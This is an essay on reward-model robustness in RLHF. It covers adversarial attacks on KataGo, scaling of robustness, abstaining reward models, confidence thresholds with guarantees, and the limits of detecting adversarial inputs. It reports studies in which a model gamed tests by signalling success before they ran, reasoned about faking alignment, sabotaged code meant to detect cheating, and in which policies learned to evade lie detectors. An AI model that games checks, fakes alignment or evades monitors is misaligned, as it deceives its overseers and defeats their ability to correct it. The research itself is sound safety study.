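KataGo's lead developer supplied the first defence by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The original attacker never won against the defended program. The researchers then trained that attacker further against it, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had taken, and the attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Another attacker learned an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no good reason.

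For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network, a type that combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which does not work that way. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might judge small groups of stones correctly but fail on large ones. The transformer had the same weakness, which made the researchers suspect that the cause was the training method, in which a program plays only against itself.

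| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on positions from known attacks | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
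| Nine rounds of attack and defence | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds are the closest of these experiments to Greenblatt's loop, and their results partly support each side. Within a round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls defending against any fixed attack quick and easy. So the corrections worked and lasted, and the drop from 81% to 4% with deeper search indicates that they also made new attacks harder.

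But the corrections carried over poorly from one variant to the next. All nine attackers used rings, but details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it differed. Tseng and colleagues report that humans find these differences subtle and every variant about equally easy to defend against. Understanding the trick in effect gives a person one correction that covers every ring, whereas KataGo had to learn variant after variant and never learned them all. Its case therefore falls somewhere between the best and the worst case of the twenty-feature example.

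The Go results are good evidence that an overseer does not become robust just because it is highly capable or has gone through several rounds of correction. Go ought to favour the defender, since KataGo is far better than any human at the game, the attacker can only make legal moves, and training consists of beating opponents. In other respects, the attackers had an easier task than a policy in RLHF. No KL penalty kept them close to normal play, and each trained against an opponent that stayed fixed until the attack was finished. The results do not contradict Greenblatt's claim that a policy can turn out well without a robust overseer, because the Go experiments had no equivalent of that policy.

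### Whether larger models are more robust

In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. If larger AI systems were more robust, the problem would shrink as systems grew. The paper called for measurements of how robustness changes with scale, to find out whether it was catching up with capability or falling behind.

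In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, again including Gleave, made such measurements on two families of language models. The largest model was about 1,800 times the size of the smallest. Most of the tests were classification tasks with a right answer, such as whether an email is spam. Two tests, on helpfulness and harmlessness, came from human preference comparisons of the kind used to train reward models. The attacks searched for a short string of text that, when added to the end of an input, made the model change a correct answer to a wrong one.

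Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a more than fiftyfold increase in size made the model easier to fool over part of the range of sizes, and on a task that compared the lengths of words, size made no difference. Among the models trained on preference data, the larger ones seemed somewhat more robust on harmlessness but not clearly so on helpfulness.

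The benefits of size were much clearer with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but more computing power, because each example took more to process. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an earlier FAR AI post on the same research, reports that larger models also generalised better. The researchers trained models to resist random strings of text, then attacked them with strings chosen by a much stronger method. Only the larger models had gained much protection. The post suggests that these models had learned a general rule, such as ignoring the end of a message if it looks suspicious. That is the best case in the twenty-feature example, where one lesson covers many attacks.

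For RLHF, this favours Greenblatt. Human labels are the scarce resource in his argument, and larger models seem to learn more from each one. These experiments needed no new human labels, though, because a spam email with a meaningless string at the end is still spam. In RLHF, someone has to judge each new kind of answer the policy produces.

Howe and colleagues also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let $D$ be the computing power spent on adversarial training, and $A$ the computing power that an attacker then needs to keep a fixed rate of success. Their results correspond roughly to

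$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1,$$

for every size of model they studied. If $s$ were one half, spending a hundred times as much on defence would force the attacker to spend only ten times as much. When both sides double their spending, the attacker therefore gains. Larger models started from a better position, and the researchers think that large enough ones might eventually cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation, and the largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

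Meaningless strings are also an unrealistic test of a reward model, since the KL penalty makes a policy unlikely to produce them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* used a more realistic attacker, a policy trained by reinforcement learning to find outputs that a reward model misjudges. It reliably found them in some of the best reward models available, including Nemotron 340B, so even a model with 340 billion parameters could be exploited. Retraining reward models on these examples made them more robust, and RLHF with the retrained models was more stable and produced better policies. The Go results suggest that a new attack on the retrained models would probably find more exploits.

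### Whether learning to exploit rewards changes wider behaviour

When Greenblatt asked which of his worries was central, Gleave said that exploits might do harm that sample cost does not measure. He described training as a path through a space of possible programs. If training starts from a harmless model and only ever rewards good behaviour, it could plausibly reach a capable model that is still harmless. If training rewards bad behaviour at some point, part of the model may come to work against its developers' interests. Gleave was unsure whether penalising the behaviour later would remove that part of the model or train it to fool the overseer more skilfully.

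Greenblatt doubted this, and Gleave later gave the point less weight himself. He said he would worry about an exploitable overseer even if developers restarted the policy from scratch after every correction.

The best-known evidence came two years later, from the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They gave a pretrained language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on artificial documents describing them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which the cheats would work. One cheat was to end the program with a success signal before the tests ran, so the grading software recorded a pass.

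The model learned to cheat, as the researchers had intended. At that point in training, its scores on a range of tests for misaligned behaviour also rose sharply, although nothing in the training had rewarded that behaviour. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. It also cooperated with users who had harmful aims. In one test, the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

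They then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, which is close to the correction that Greenblatt relied on. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations resembling those prompts but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with software tools. This partly answers Gleave's question about what a late correction does, because the training removed the bad behaviour only from the kind of output that people had judged. A developer who looked only at conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

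The researchers found three remedies that worked. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to use more varied situations in the RLHF stage, which suggests that the correction had failed because it was too narrow. The third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on the other tests was 75% to 90% lower.

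That result matters for Gleave's argument because the rewards and the cheating were almost the same with and without the extra instruction. A wrong reward was evidently not enough to cause most of the damage. According to the researchers, language models learn from text in which cheating is associated with other kinds of bad conduct, so training a model to cheat also makes those other kinds more likely. Telling the model that the cheating is allowed breaks the association.

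The exploits in this study were flaws in grading software, not errors in a learned reward model's predictions of human judgments, and the model had seen descriptions of the cheats beforehand. Whether the result carries over to learned reward models probably depends on the exploit. People wouldn't associate dishonesty with a policy that adds headings because its reward model overrates them, or with the version of ChatGPT that kept mentioning goblins. Greenblatt's expectation that such exploits would be harmless still looks reasonable. Inventing references or claiming to have finished undone work is much closer to the cheating in the Anthropic study, and learned reward models may well reward such answers.

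Even for cheating on code, the effect does not always appear, as Yudelson and Ivanov found with models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. To test for it directly with learned reward models, researchers could train one policy against a reward model with a harmless flaw, such as a preference for headings, and another against one that overrates false claims, then give both the tests from the Anthropic study. If only the second policy became misaligned, developers could save Gleave's rollback for exploits that involve dishonesty and handle the rest with ordinary relabelling.

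## The proposal to train reward models to say "I don't know"

Gleave said the best argument he could see for Greenblatt's view was that an overseer could answer "I don't know". Scalable oversight already has to deal with people who answer "I don't know" about many outputs. So developers could perhaps train a reward model that matches people's judgements perfectly on a large share of inputs and returns "I don't know" on the rest, including adversarial inputs and outputs that people cannot judge. They would then use scalable oversight to settle those cases.

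Suppose a policy produces an ordinary summary, a summary full of invented references in a format the reward model has never seen, and a forty-page proof. The reward model scores the ordinary summary and abstains on the other two. A person checks the references and rejects the second summary. People working with AI assistants judge the proof, perhaps by watching two systems debate it. Both verdicts become training data. An exploit then leads to a request for a label instead of an undeserved reward, so a weak reward model requires more labels but does little other harm, as Greenblatt had claimed.

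### What the proposal assumes

The proposal works only if a model can detect an adversarial input more easily than it can score one correctly. Gleave thought this plausible, although he believed that detection was far from solved and suspected that full robustness was impossible. Detection seems to require less knowledge than scoring. A model that wasn't trained on a certain format can't reliably predict how people would rate it, but it might detect that the format is unfamiliar.

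The reward model also has to abstain rarely enough that people can score the outputs it leaves. With one output for each of InstructGPT's 31,000 training prompts, a reward model that abstains on 1% of outputs would leave 310 for people to score, and one that abstains on half would leave 15,500. At the higher rate, developers would be close to having people score everything, which would make the reward model pointless.

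Finally, the proposal needs a way to resolve abstentions. If people with AI assistance can't judge the proof either, the answer remains "I don't know", but the training algorithm still needs a numerical reward. If they misjudge the proof, the reward model learns to give the wrong verdict confidently.

### Where the labels could come from

A model can learn from examples when to abstain, but ordinary comparison data contains no examples of "I don't know". The closest label is a tie, and developers usually discard ties. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a typical case, in which 3,600 comparisons of legal answers produced only 1,220 usable preferences because the rest were ties.

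Discarding ties has a cost. A standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model allows for them by adding a parameter $\theta \ge 1$:

$$P(\text{person prefers } y_1) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \theta e^{r_2}},$$

with the same formula for $y_2$ and the remaining probability going to a tie. Suppose that $\theta = 3$ and that one answer truly leads by two points. People then prefer it 71% of the time, prefer the other answer 4% of the time, and call a tie in the remaining 25%. If developers discard the ties, an ordinary reward model learns a lead of 2.8 points. If they force people to choose and people toss a coin, it learns a lead of 1.6 points. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also concludes that a reward model trained without a tie option can seriously misjudge the strength of people's preferences. That matters for abstention because a simple confidence rule treats a large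 lead as certainty.

Someone who rates two correct solutions as tied still knows what they think of them, so the reward model should be trained to give both the same score. Training it to abstain on ties would waste oversight on easy cases.

Disagreement between people is a better sign of doubt. If five people judge the same pair and split three to two, developers can label it "I don't know". This takes five labels for one training example. Alternatively, people can say that they cannot judge, as in the 2017 system, if developers keep those answers as training data.

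An explicit "unknown" option gives less reliable results when the judge is a language model. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models declined to answer some questions when they had such an option, but without it they got about 66% of those questions right, against 50% for guessing. The models attributed nearly all of their abstentions to the questions being unanswerable. Models can also answer when they should abstain. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), they often fill gaps in someone's stated preferences with arbitrary assumptions, such as alphabetical order, and offering an uncertainty option stops this only in some settings.

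None of these methods supplies abstention labels for the exploits that people can recognise. People who look at invented references agree that the answer is bad, so they label it "bad" rather than "I don't know". Developers could instead take the labels from the reward model's own failures. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for a model that answers factual questions. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was correct, replaced the right answer in the training data with "I don't know". Developers could similarly find human-labelled outputs that a reward model persistently misjudges and train it to abstain on them.

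But by then the developers already know the correct verdict and could teach the model that instead. Teaching it to abstain is better only if a lesson such as "this looks unfamiliar" carries over to new exploits more widely than "this answer is bad". The lesson can also carry over too widely. After Wei and colleagues trained a model on their "I don't know" labels by ordinary fine-tuning, it abstained on 91% of grade-school mathematics problems, although the original model had solved 83%.

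### A threshold with a guarantee

Developers can avoid abstention labels altogether by using a confidence threshold. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, worked out how to set the threshold so that the verdicts above it come with a guarantee. Their judges were language models prompted to choose the better of two answers, but the method suits any model that gives a verdict $f(x)$ with a confidence $c(x)$. The developer chooses a tolerable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and looks for a threshold $\lambda$ such that

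$$P\big(f(x) = \text{majority human verdict} \,\big|\, c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

The threshold comes from a sample of human labels, so an unlucky sample could give a bad threshold. The developer therefore also chooses a small probability $\delta$ with which the guarantee may fail.

The procedure needs a few hundred human-labelled pairs, 500 in most of the experiments. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the pairs that the judge answers and the judge's errors among them. It then computes an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which that few errors or fewer would occur with probability at least $\delta$. When the bound rises above $\alpha$, the procedure stops and keeps the previous threshold.

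Suppose $\alpha = \delta = 10\%$, and at one threshold the judge answers 200 pairs and gets 10 wrong. The observed error rate is 5% and the bound is about 7.6%, so the threshold passes. At a lower threshold, the judge answers 300 pairs and gets 24 wrong. The observed rate is 8%, which is still below 10%, but the bound is about 10.4%, so the threshold fails.

This caution makes a large difference. On a dataset of summaries, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with people and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. Choosing the threshold by GPT-4's observed error rate met the target in only 47.5% of the splits. Their method, which tries cheaper judges before GPT-4, met it in 90.8% of them, in line with the 90% of splits they guarantee.

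The guarantee holds for almost any confidence measure, but a poor measure leads to far more abstentions. GPT-4's own probabilities were badly overconfident. On one set of chatbot answers, they differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced this to under 10 points with a method called simulated annotators. They showed GPT-4 five choices by one human annotator and asked it to predict that annotator's verdict on a new pair. They repeated this for five annotators and averaged the results, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. This approximates the disagreement labels described above without needing five people to label every pair.

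To check whether the system abstained on the right pairs, Jung and colleagues gave 600 chatbot comparisons to three to five people each. On average, 90.2% of the people agreed with the majority on pairs that the system had answered, and 81.5% on pairs where it had abstained. The difference is in the right direction, but groups of that size would average about 69% to 75% if everyone chose at random, so people mostly agreed on the abstained pairs too. Many of these abstentions probably came from the judge's weakness rather than real ambiguity.

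With a 90% target, the judges abstained on 44% of the pairs of summaries, and with an 85% target, they abstained on 37% of the pairs of chatbot answers. If a reward model abstained 44% of the time on InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, the developers would have about 13,700 outputs to settle on each pass through the prompts. Stronger judges than those of 2024 should abstain less often, but disagreement between people limits how far the rate can fall.

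*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) obtains more verdicts than Jung and colleagues' method but gives a weaker guarantee. It has the judge compare each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities, because language models often favour whichever answer comes first. To test a threshold, SCOPE adds $\alpha$ for every correct verdict on the calibration data and subtracts $1-\alpha$ for every wrong one, then accepts the threshold if the total is at least 1. In the example above, 276 correct and 24 wrong verdicts give $27.6 - 21.6 = 6$, so SCOPE accepts the threshold that the earlier method rejects. However, SCOPE controls the error rate only on average over possible calibration samples, whereas Jung and colleagues bound the chance of drawing a sample that leads to too high an error rate. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the idea to more than two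 answers. The judge first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people would like best, then picks one answer if it can certify the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on.

### Why the guarantee lapses during training

All these guarantees assume that the outputs a judge evaluates later resemble those in the calibration sample. Jung and colleagues departed mildly from this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials, but at a 90% target it abstained on 68% of the pairs.

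Unlike those chatbots, a policy in RLHF is trained against its judge, and it can find the errors that the guarantee explicitly permits. If the reward model overrates some outputs by only 0.11 points, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$ triples their odds. If those outputs account for all of a certified error rate of 10%, the rate rises to 25%.

Developers can recalibrate when the data shift. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee can break in that case, and recommends monitoring for drift and then searching for a new threshold. The search requires no retraining, but it does require human labels on the new outputs. Forty rounds with 500 labels each would take 20,000 labels, and with $\delta = 10\%$ the guarantee could be expected to fail in up to four of the rounds. The guarantee would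 also cover only the policy at the start of each round, because further training would change the policy.

Some newer methods offer guarantees that allow for shifts in the inputs. *CS-WCP* (2026) covers known groups of inputs that arrive in uncertain proportions. Its judge returns a set of possible verdicts, and users are meant to treat a large set as an abstention. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) combines certified abstention with a way to detect and adapt to changes in the stream of inputs. These methods help if the policy starts producing more of a familiar kind of answer, but their guarantees don't cover an exploit outside the known groups until somebody labels examples of it.

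### What an abstained output should earn

The choice of reward for abstained outputs can undo the benefit of even a very good detector.

Suppose that honest outputs score 0.6. Exploits score 0.9 when the reward model answers, but it abstains on 95% of them. If an abstained output earns $a$, an exploit earns on average

$$0.95\,a + 0.05 \times 0.9.$$

With $a = 0$, this is 0.045, and honest outputs get much more reward than exploits. With $a = 0.6$, which seems a fair neutral value, it is 0.615. Exploits then get more reward on average, because they get as much as an honest output when the reward model abstains and more when it doesn't.

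Developers might instead leave abstained outputs out of training. The only exploits left are then those on which the reward model did not abstain, and each of them scored 0.9. How quickly they affect the model being trained depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces each answer according to how far its reward lies above the group's average. For example, a group might contain 80 honest answers and 20 exploits, 19 of which lead to abstentions. For this group, the last column of the table adds up the differences from the average over the exploits that remain in training.

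| Treatment of abstained outputs | Average reward of an exploit | Total push on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.045 | −8.88 |
| Reward of 0.6 | 0.615 | +0.24 |
| Left out of training | 0.9, uncaught exploits only | +0.30 |
| Human label of 0.1 | 0.14 | −7.36 |

Leaving outputs out greatly slows the learning of exploits, since 19 of the 20 earn no reward. But the remaining one still reinforces exploits, and nothing in the reward discourages them.

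In this example, honest outputs earn the higher reward as long as $a$ is below about 0.58. That limit doesn't apply to every prompt, because the Bradley-Terry model leaves the zero point of the scores arbitrary for each prompt. A fixed reward of 0 may be very low for one prompt and high for another. If honest answers to a harder prompt score only 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.16. A reward of 0.58 would then make almost any abstained output worth more than an honest attempt, and the policy could earn it by writing something too obscure for the reward model to assess. Developers therefore have to set $a$ relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

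A low value of $a$ also penalizes good outputs that look unfamiliar, because the reward model abstains on those too. Suppose that people would give an unusual but excellent answer 0.9, and that the reward model abstains on such answers 80% of the time. With $a = 0$, their average reward is 0.18, so training replaces them with ordinary answers that get 0.6. To prevent this, $a$ must be at least 0.525. Only values between 0.525 and 0.58 would protect the excellent answers and still discourage exploits. If the reward model abstains on both kinds of output 95% of the time, they get the same average reward whatever the value of $a$, so training can't favor the excellent answers over the exploits.

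A human label can separate the exploit from the excellent answer, as the last row of the table suggests. Their averages would then be 0.14 and 0.9. A second opinion from a stronger model, as in the system of Xu and colleagues, could do the same if that model judged correctly. A fixed value is therefore a stopgap for outputs that nobody has yet assessed. It works worst on the outputs for which the proposal matters most, such as an original proof that people cannot follow. Such a proof is unfamiliar, and giving it a low reward teaches the policy to write conventional ones.

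### How policies respond when "I don't know" pays

Few experiments have directly tested this choice for reward models, but several have varied the reward given when the policy itself abstains. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues gave a language model 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If that reward is $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. The table shows the results for a model with 8 billion parameters on factual questions, with access to retrieved documents.

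| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even chance of being right | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Before training, the model answered 48.8% of questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly. As predicted, it abstained more when trained with a higher reward for abstaining. Raising that reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and correct ones by 6.1. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with a reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with −1 was wrong nearly every time.

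*TIAR* (2026) criticises the fixed abstention reward of 0 because it sets the same 50% threshold for easy and hard questions. It proposes a reward of $1 - 2\hat{p}$ for abstaining, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's other attempts at the question that were correct. This reward ranges from 1 if all those attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed. An abstaining reward model could similarly tie the value of an abstained output to the scores of other answers to the prompt, although this would depend on those scores being reliable.

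TruthRL also shows that a poor checker can make a policy abstain too often. The main experiments used a language model to compare answers with the known correct ones. When Wei and colleagues substituted a simple rule-based checker, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and got practically none right. The counterpart in RLHF would be a reward model that undervalues honest answers. The policy would then earn more reward by getting the reward model to abstain than by trying to answer well, even if the reward for an abstention looked modest.

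The analogy between the two settings is imperfect because TruthRL's policy can always abstain by writing a few words, while a policy trained against an abstaining reward model has to discover which outputs make the reward model abstain.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a closer match to the worked example, a choice between a sure payment and a risky one. In one of their tasks, a model has to decide whether a program is correct. It earns $b$ for answering "correct", with no check. It earns $r$ for answering "buggy" only if it supplies an input on which the program fails, which it does with probability $p$. Comparing average rewards predicts that the model will keep looking for bugs if $pr$ exceeds $b$ and will otherwise call every program correct. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run in which $pr$ exceeded $b$ ended with the model abandoning the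 risky answer. This supports comparing average rewards, as the worked example does.

The researchers also found that rewards for one kind of item affect how models treat other kinds. When the average reward for finding a bug was three times that for saying "correct", two models began to call about half of the correct programs buggy. Before training, they had recognised 80% and 74% of those programs as correct. A low reward for abstained outputs might similarly drive the policy away from good answers that resemble them, including some that the reward model would have scored.

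Success rates also changed during training. In nine pairs of runs on logic problems, the risky answer initially earned less reward on average than the sure one. One run in each pair used a real checker, and the other gave rewards at random with the same initial average. The model kept giving the risky answer in five of the nine runs with a real checker, because it got better at passing the check, and in none of the runs with random rewards.

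Training against an abstaining reward model could teach the policy to produce exploits that don't trigger an abstention. A 95% catch rate measured before this training may not last, because if the 5% of exploits that pass have something in common, training will favour that feature. Exploits earn more on average than honest outputs once two thirds of them pass if abstained outputs are worth 0, but once only a quarter pass if abstained outputs are worth 0.5. A low value for abstained outputs therefore gives the developers more time to notice that exploits are getting through.

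*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with an imperfect detector can make a policy either honest or evasive. When the detector caught about 70% of deceptive answers, training with a weak KL penalty led to policies that mostly produced deceptive answers the detector missed, while a strong penalty kept them largely honest. When the detector caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* introduces three test environments for studying how to penalise detected exploits without teaching the policy to evade detection. The effect of any reward developers choose for abstained outputs likewise depends on how well the detector keeps working as training pushes the policy to evade it.

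## Whether adversarial inputs can be detected

Gleave's proposal needs a reward model that can recognise adversarial inputs more easily than it can score them correctly. For one well-studied kind, recognition is only slightly easier. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) considered ordinary inputs that an attacker changes slightly, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels, and measured the size of the change as a distance. He proved that one can turn any detector that withstands changes up to a distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$ and never abstains.

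### How a detector becomes a classifier

Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also abstain. It fails on an ordinary input $x$ with correct label $y$ if it abstains on $x$, gives $x$ a label other than $y$, or gives a wrong label to any input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Abstaining on changed inputs is allowed, but abstaining on $x$ counts as a failure because otherwise a detector that rejected every input would be perfect.

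Suppose that the detector does not fail on $x$, and that an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The new classifier receives only $\hat{x}$ and works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label, which is correct because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. There is always at least one, because $x$ itself lies in that range.
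3. The classifier returns the detector's label for the input it found, $x'$. A detour is never shorter than the direct route, so

$$d(x,x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} \;=\; \epsilon.$$

The detector gives no wrong labels within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ must be $y$. This means the classifier can be wrong only on inputs where the detector fails. If the detector fails on 10% of ordinary inputs, an attacker limited to $\epsilon/2$ can fool the classifier on at most 10% of them.

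To see why the distance halves, suppose inputs are points on a line, with $x$ at 0 and $\epsilon = 4$. The detector answers "seven" between −1 and 1 and abstains on all other points between −4 and 4. If the attacker moves the input to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4 and finds only points where the detector answers "seven" or abstains. If the attacker moves it to 3, the search runs from 1 to 5, and a point near 5 may belong to another class. Error-correcting codes show the same effect. Sending every bit three times lets a receiver detect up to two flipped bits in each group but correct only one.

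### The cost in labels and in computing

The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. Even if each value could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be more than $10^{1400}$ images to check. More efficient searches exist, but none is guaranteed to find an acceptable image when the detector is a neural network.

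However, the search needs no new labels, because it takes an already trained detector and changes only how its answers are used. If 10,000 labels were enough to learn a detector for distance $\epsilon$, the same 10,000 would also give a robust classifier for $\epsilon/2$. So if robust classification at $\epsilon/2$ takes 100,000 labels, no method can learn the detector from 10,000. In this setting, abstaining cannot save many labels compared with robust classification at half the distance.

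Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector for $\epsilon$ that abstains whenever some input within $\epsilon/2$ would get a different label. So, ignoring computing time, the option to abstain only doubles the size of the change a classifier can withstand. On a standard set of small photographs, the best classifier he considered was right on 79% of the images when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, and on 85% when the limit was 2 steps. With the option to abstain, it could in principle reach 85% at 4 steps.

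He then used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he worked out how good a classifier its claimed results implied. In 12 of the 14 cases, that classifier was far better than the best one known. One detector's claims implied a classifier that would withstand certain changes on 75% of images, while the best known classifier managed 30%. Another detector supposedly coped with changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, which are large enough for an attacker to turn one digit into another. None of the 14 papers mentioned a breakthrough in classification. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

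A mathematical proof of robustness rules out this kind of overstatement, and the results for provably robust detectors closely fit the theorem. The best provably robust classifier reached 39% at 4 steps, and a provably robust detector reached 37% at 8 steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover computing time, so some tasks may have a practical detector but no practical robust classifier. Tramèr doubted that this gap matters much for images. Other researchers had proved that, for a simple artificial task, robustness requires more data no matter how much computing power is available. Classifiers trained on attacked images can also get every attacked training image right and still fail on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. For some other artificial tasks, though, the obstacle is computing power.

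The guarantee also weakens if the detector often abstains on ordinary inputs, since each of those abstentions counts as a failure. Jung and colleagues' judges abstained on 44% of pairs of summaries. A detector with that abstention rate would give a classifier whose guarantee covers at most 56% of inputs, so the theorem does not rule out a detector that uses little compute but has low coverage.

The biggest gap between Tramèr's proof and reward models is the proof's reliance on distance between inputs. The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and text has such measures, such as the number of words that differ. But it also assumes that every input close to $x$ has the same correct label as $x$, and adding the word "not" to an answer can make it wrong. A policy in RLHF also writes its answers from scratch, so an exploit usually isn't a slightly altered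 version of a good answer, and the search then has no $x$ to find. Some other theorems about abstention cover arbitrary test inputs and need no measure of distance. Tramèr's result therefore doesn't refute Gleave's proposal, but it undermines the intuition that spotting an unfamiliar input must take much less knowledge than judging it.

Detectors have a poor record in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten image detectors they examined by targeting each one specifically. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models, some of them detectors. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the defences' original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

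A policy in training is more like these attackers than like a fixed test, since it can learn to write exploits that don't trigger an abstention. It is a weaker attacker, though, because the KL penalty limits how far it can move from the reference model and it learns only from outputs it samples. None of the 12 defences involved a reward model, so experiments on reward models are better evidence.

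### Disagreement as a signal for abstaining

The usual way to find where a reward model is unreliable is to train several, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. The models are trained on the same human comparisons but start from different random settings, so they should disagree mainly where the comparisons don't determine the score. Christiano and colleagues used this disagreement in 2017 to choose which clips to show people. A reward model could also abstain when the ensemble disagrees.

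Researchers have mostly used disagreement between reward models to lower an output's score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a constant $\lambda$ times the variance. Suppose an exploit gets scores of 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and an honest answer gets 0.8 from all five. The average ranks the exploit higher, at 1.0 against 0.8. The lowest score ranks the honest answer higher, and so does the variance penalty if $\lambda$ is at least 0.2.

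| Rule | Exploit | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A single ensemble member that overrates the exploit is enough to raise the exploit's average score above the honest answer's, while the two cautious rules still score the honest answer higher. Abstaining whenever the variance exceeds some threshold would also catch the exploit, without changing the honest answer's score.

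To test the rules, Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' method of using a large reward model in place of people. In some runs, they also mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs to imitate human disagreement. They first tried best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ outputs from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 draws, the true quality of the selected output never declined under either cautious rule. It did decline under the average when the labels contained errors.

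Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only in combination with a KL penalty, although a very weak penalty of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the policy noticeably worse. When the policy trained on the average score with mislabelled data, the variance between the five models rose about two and a half times, but by only about 20% when that variance counted against the policy.

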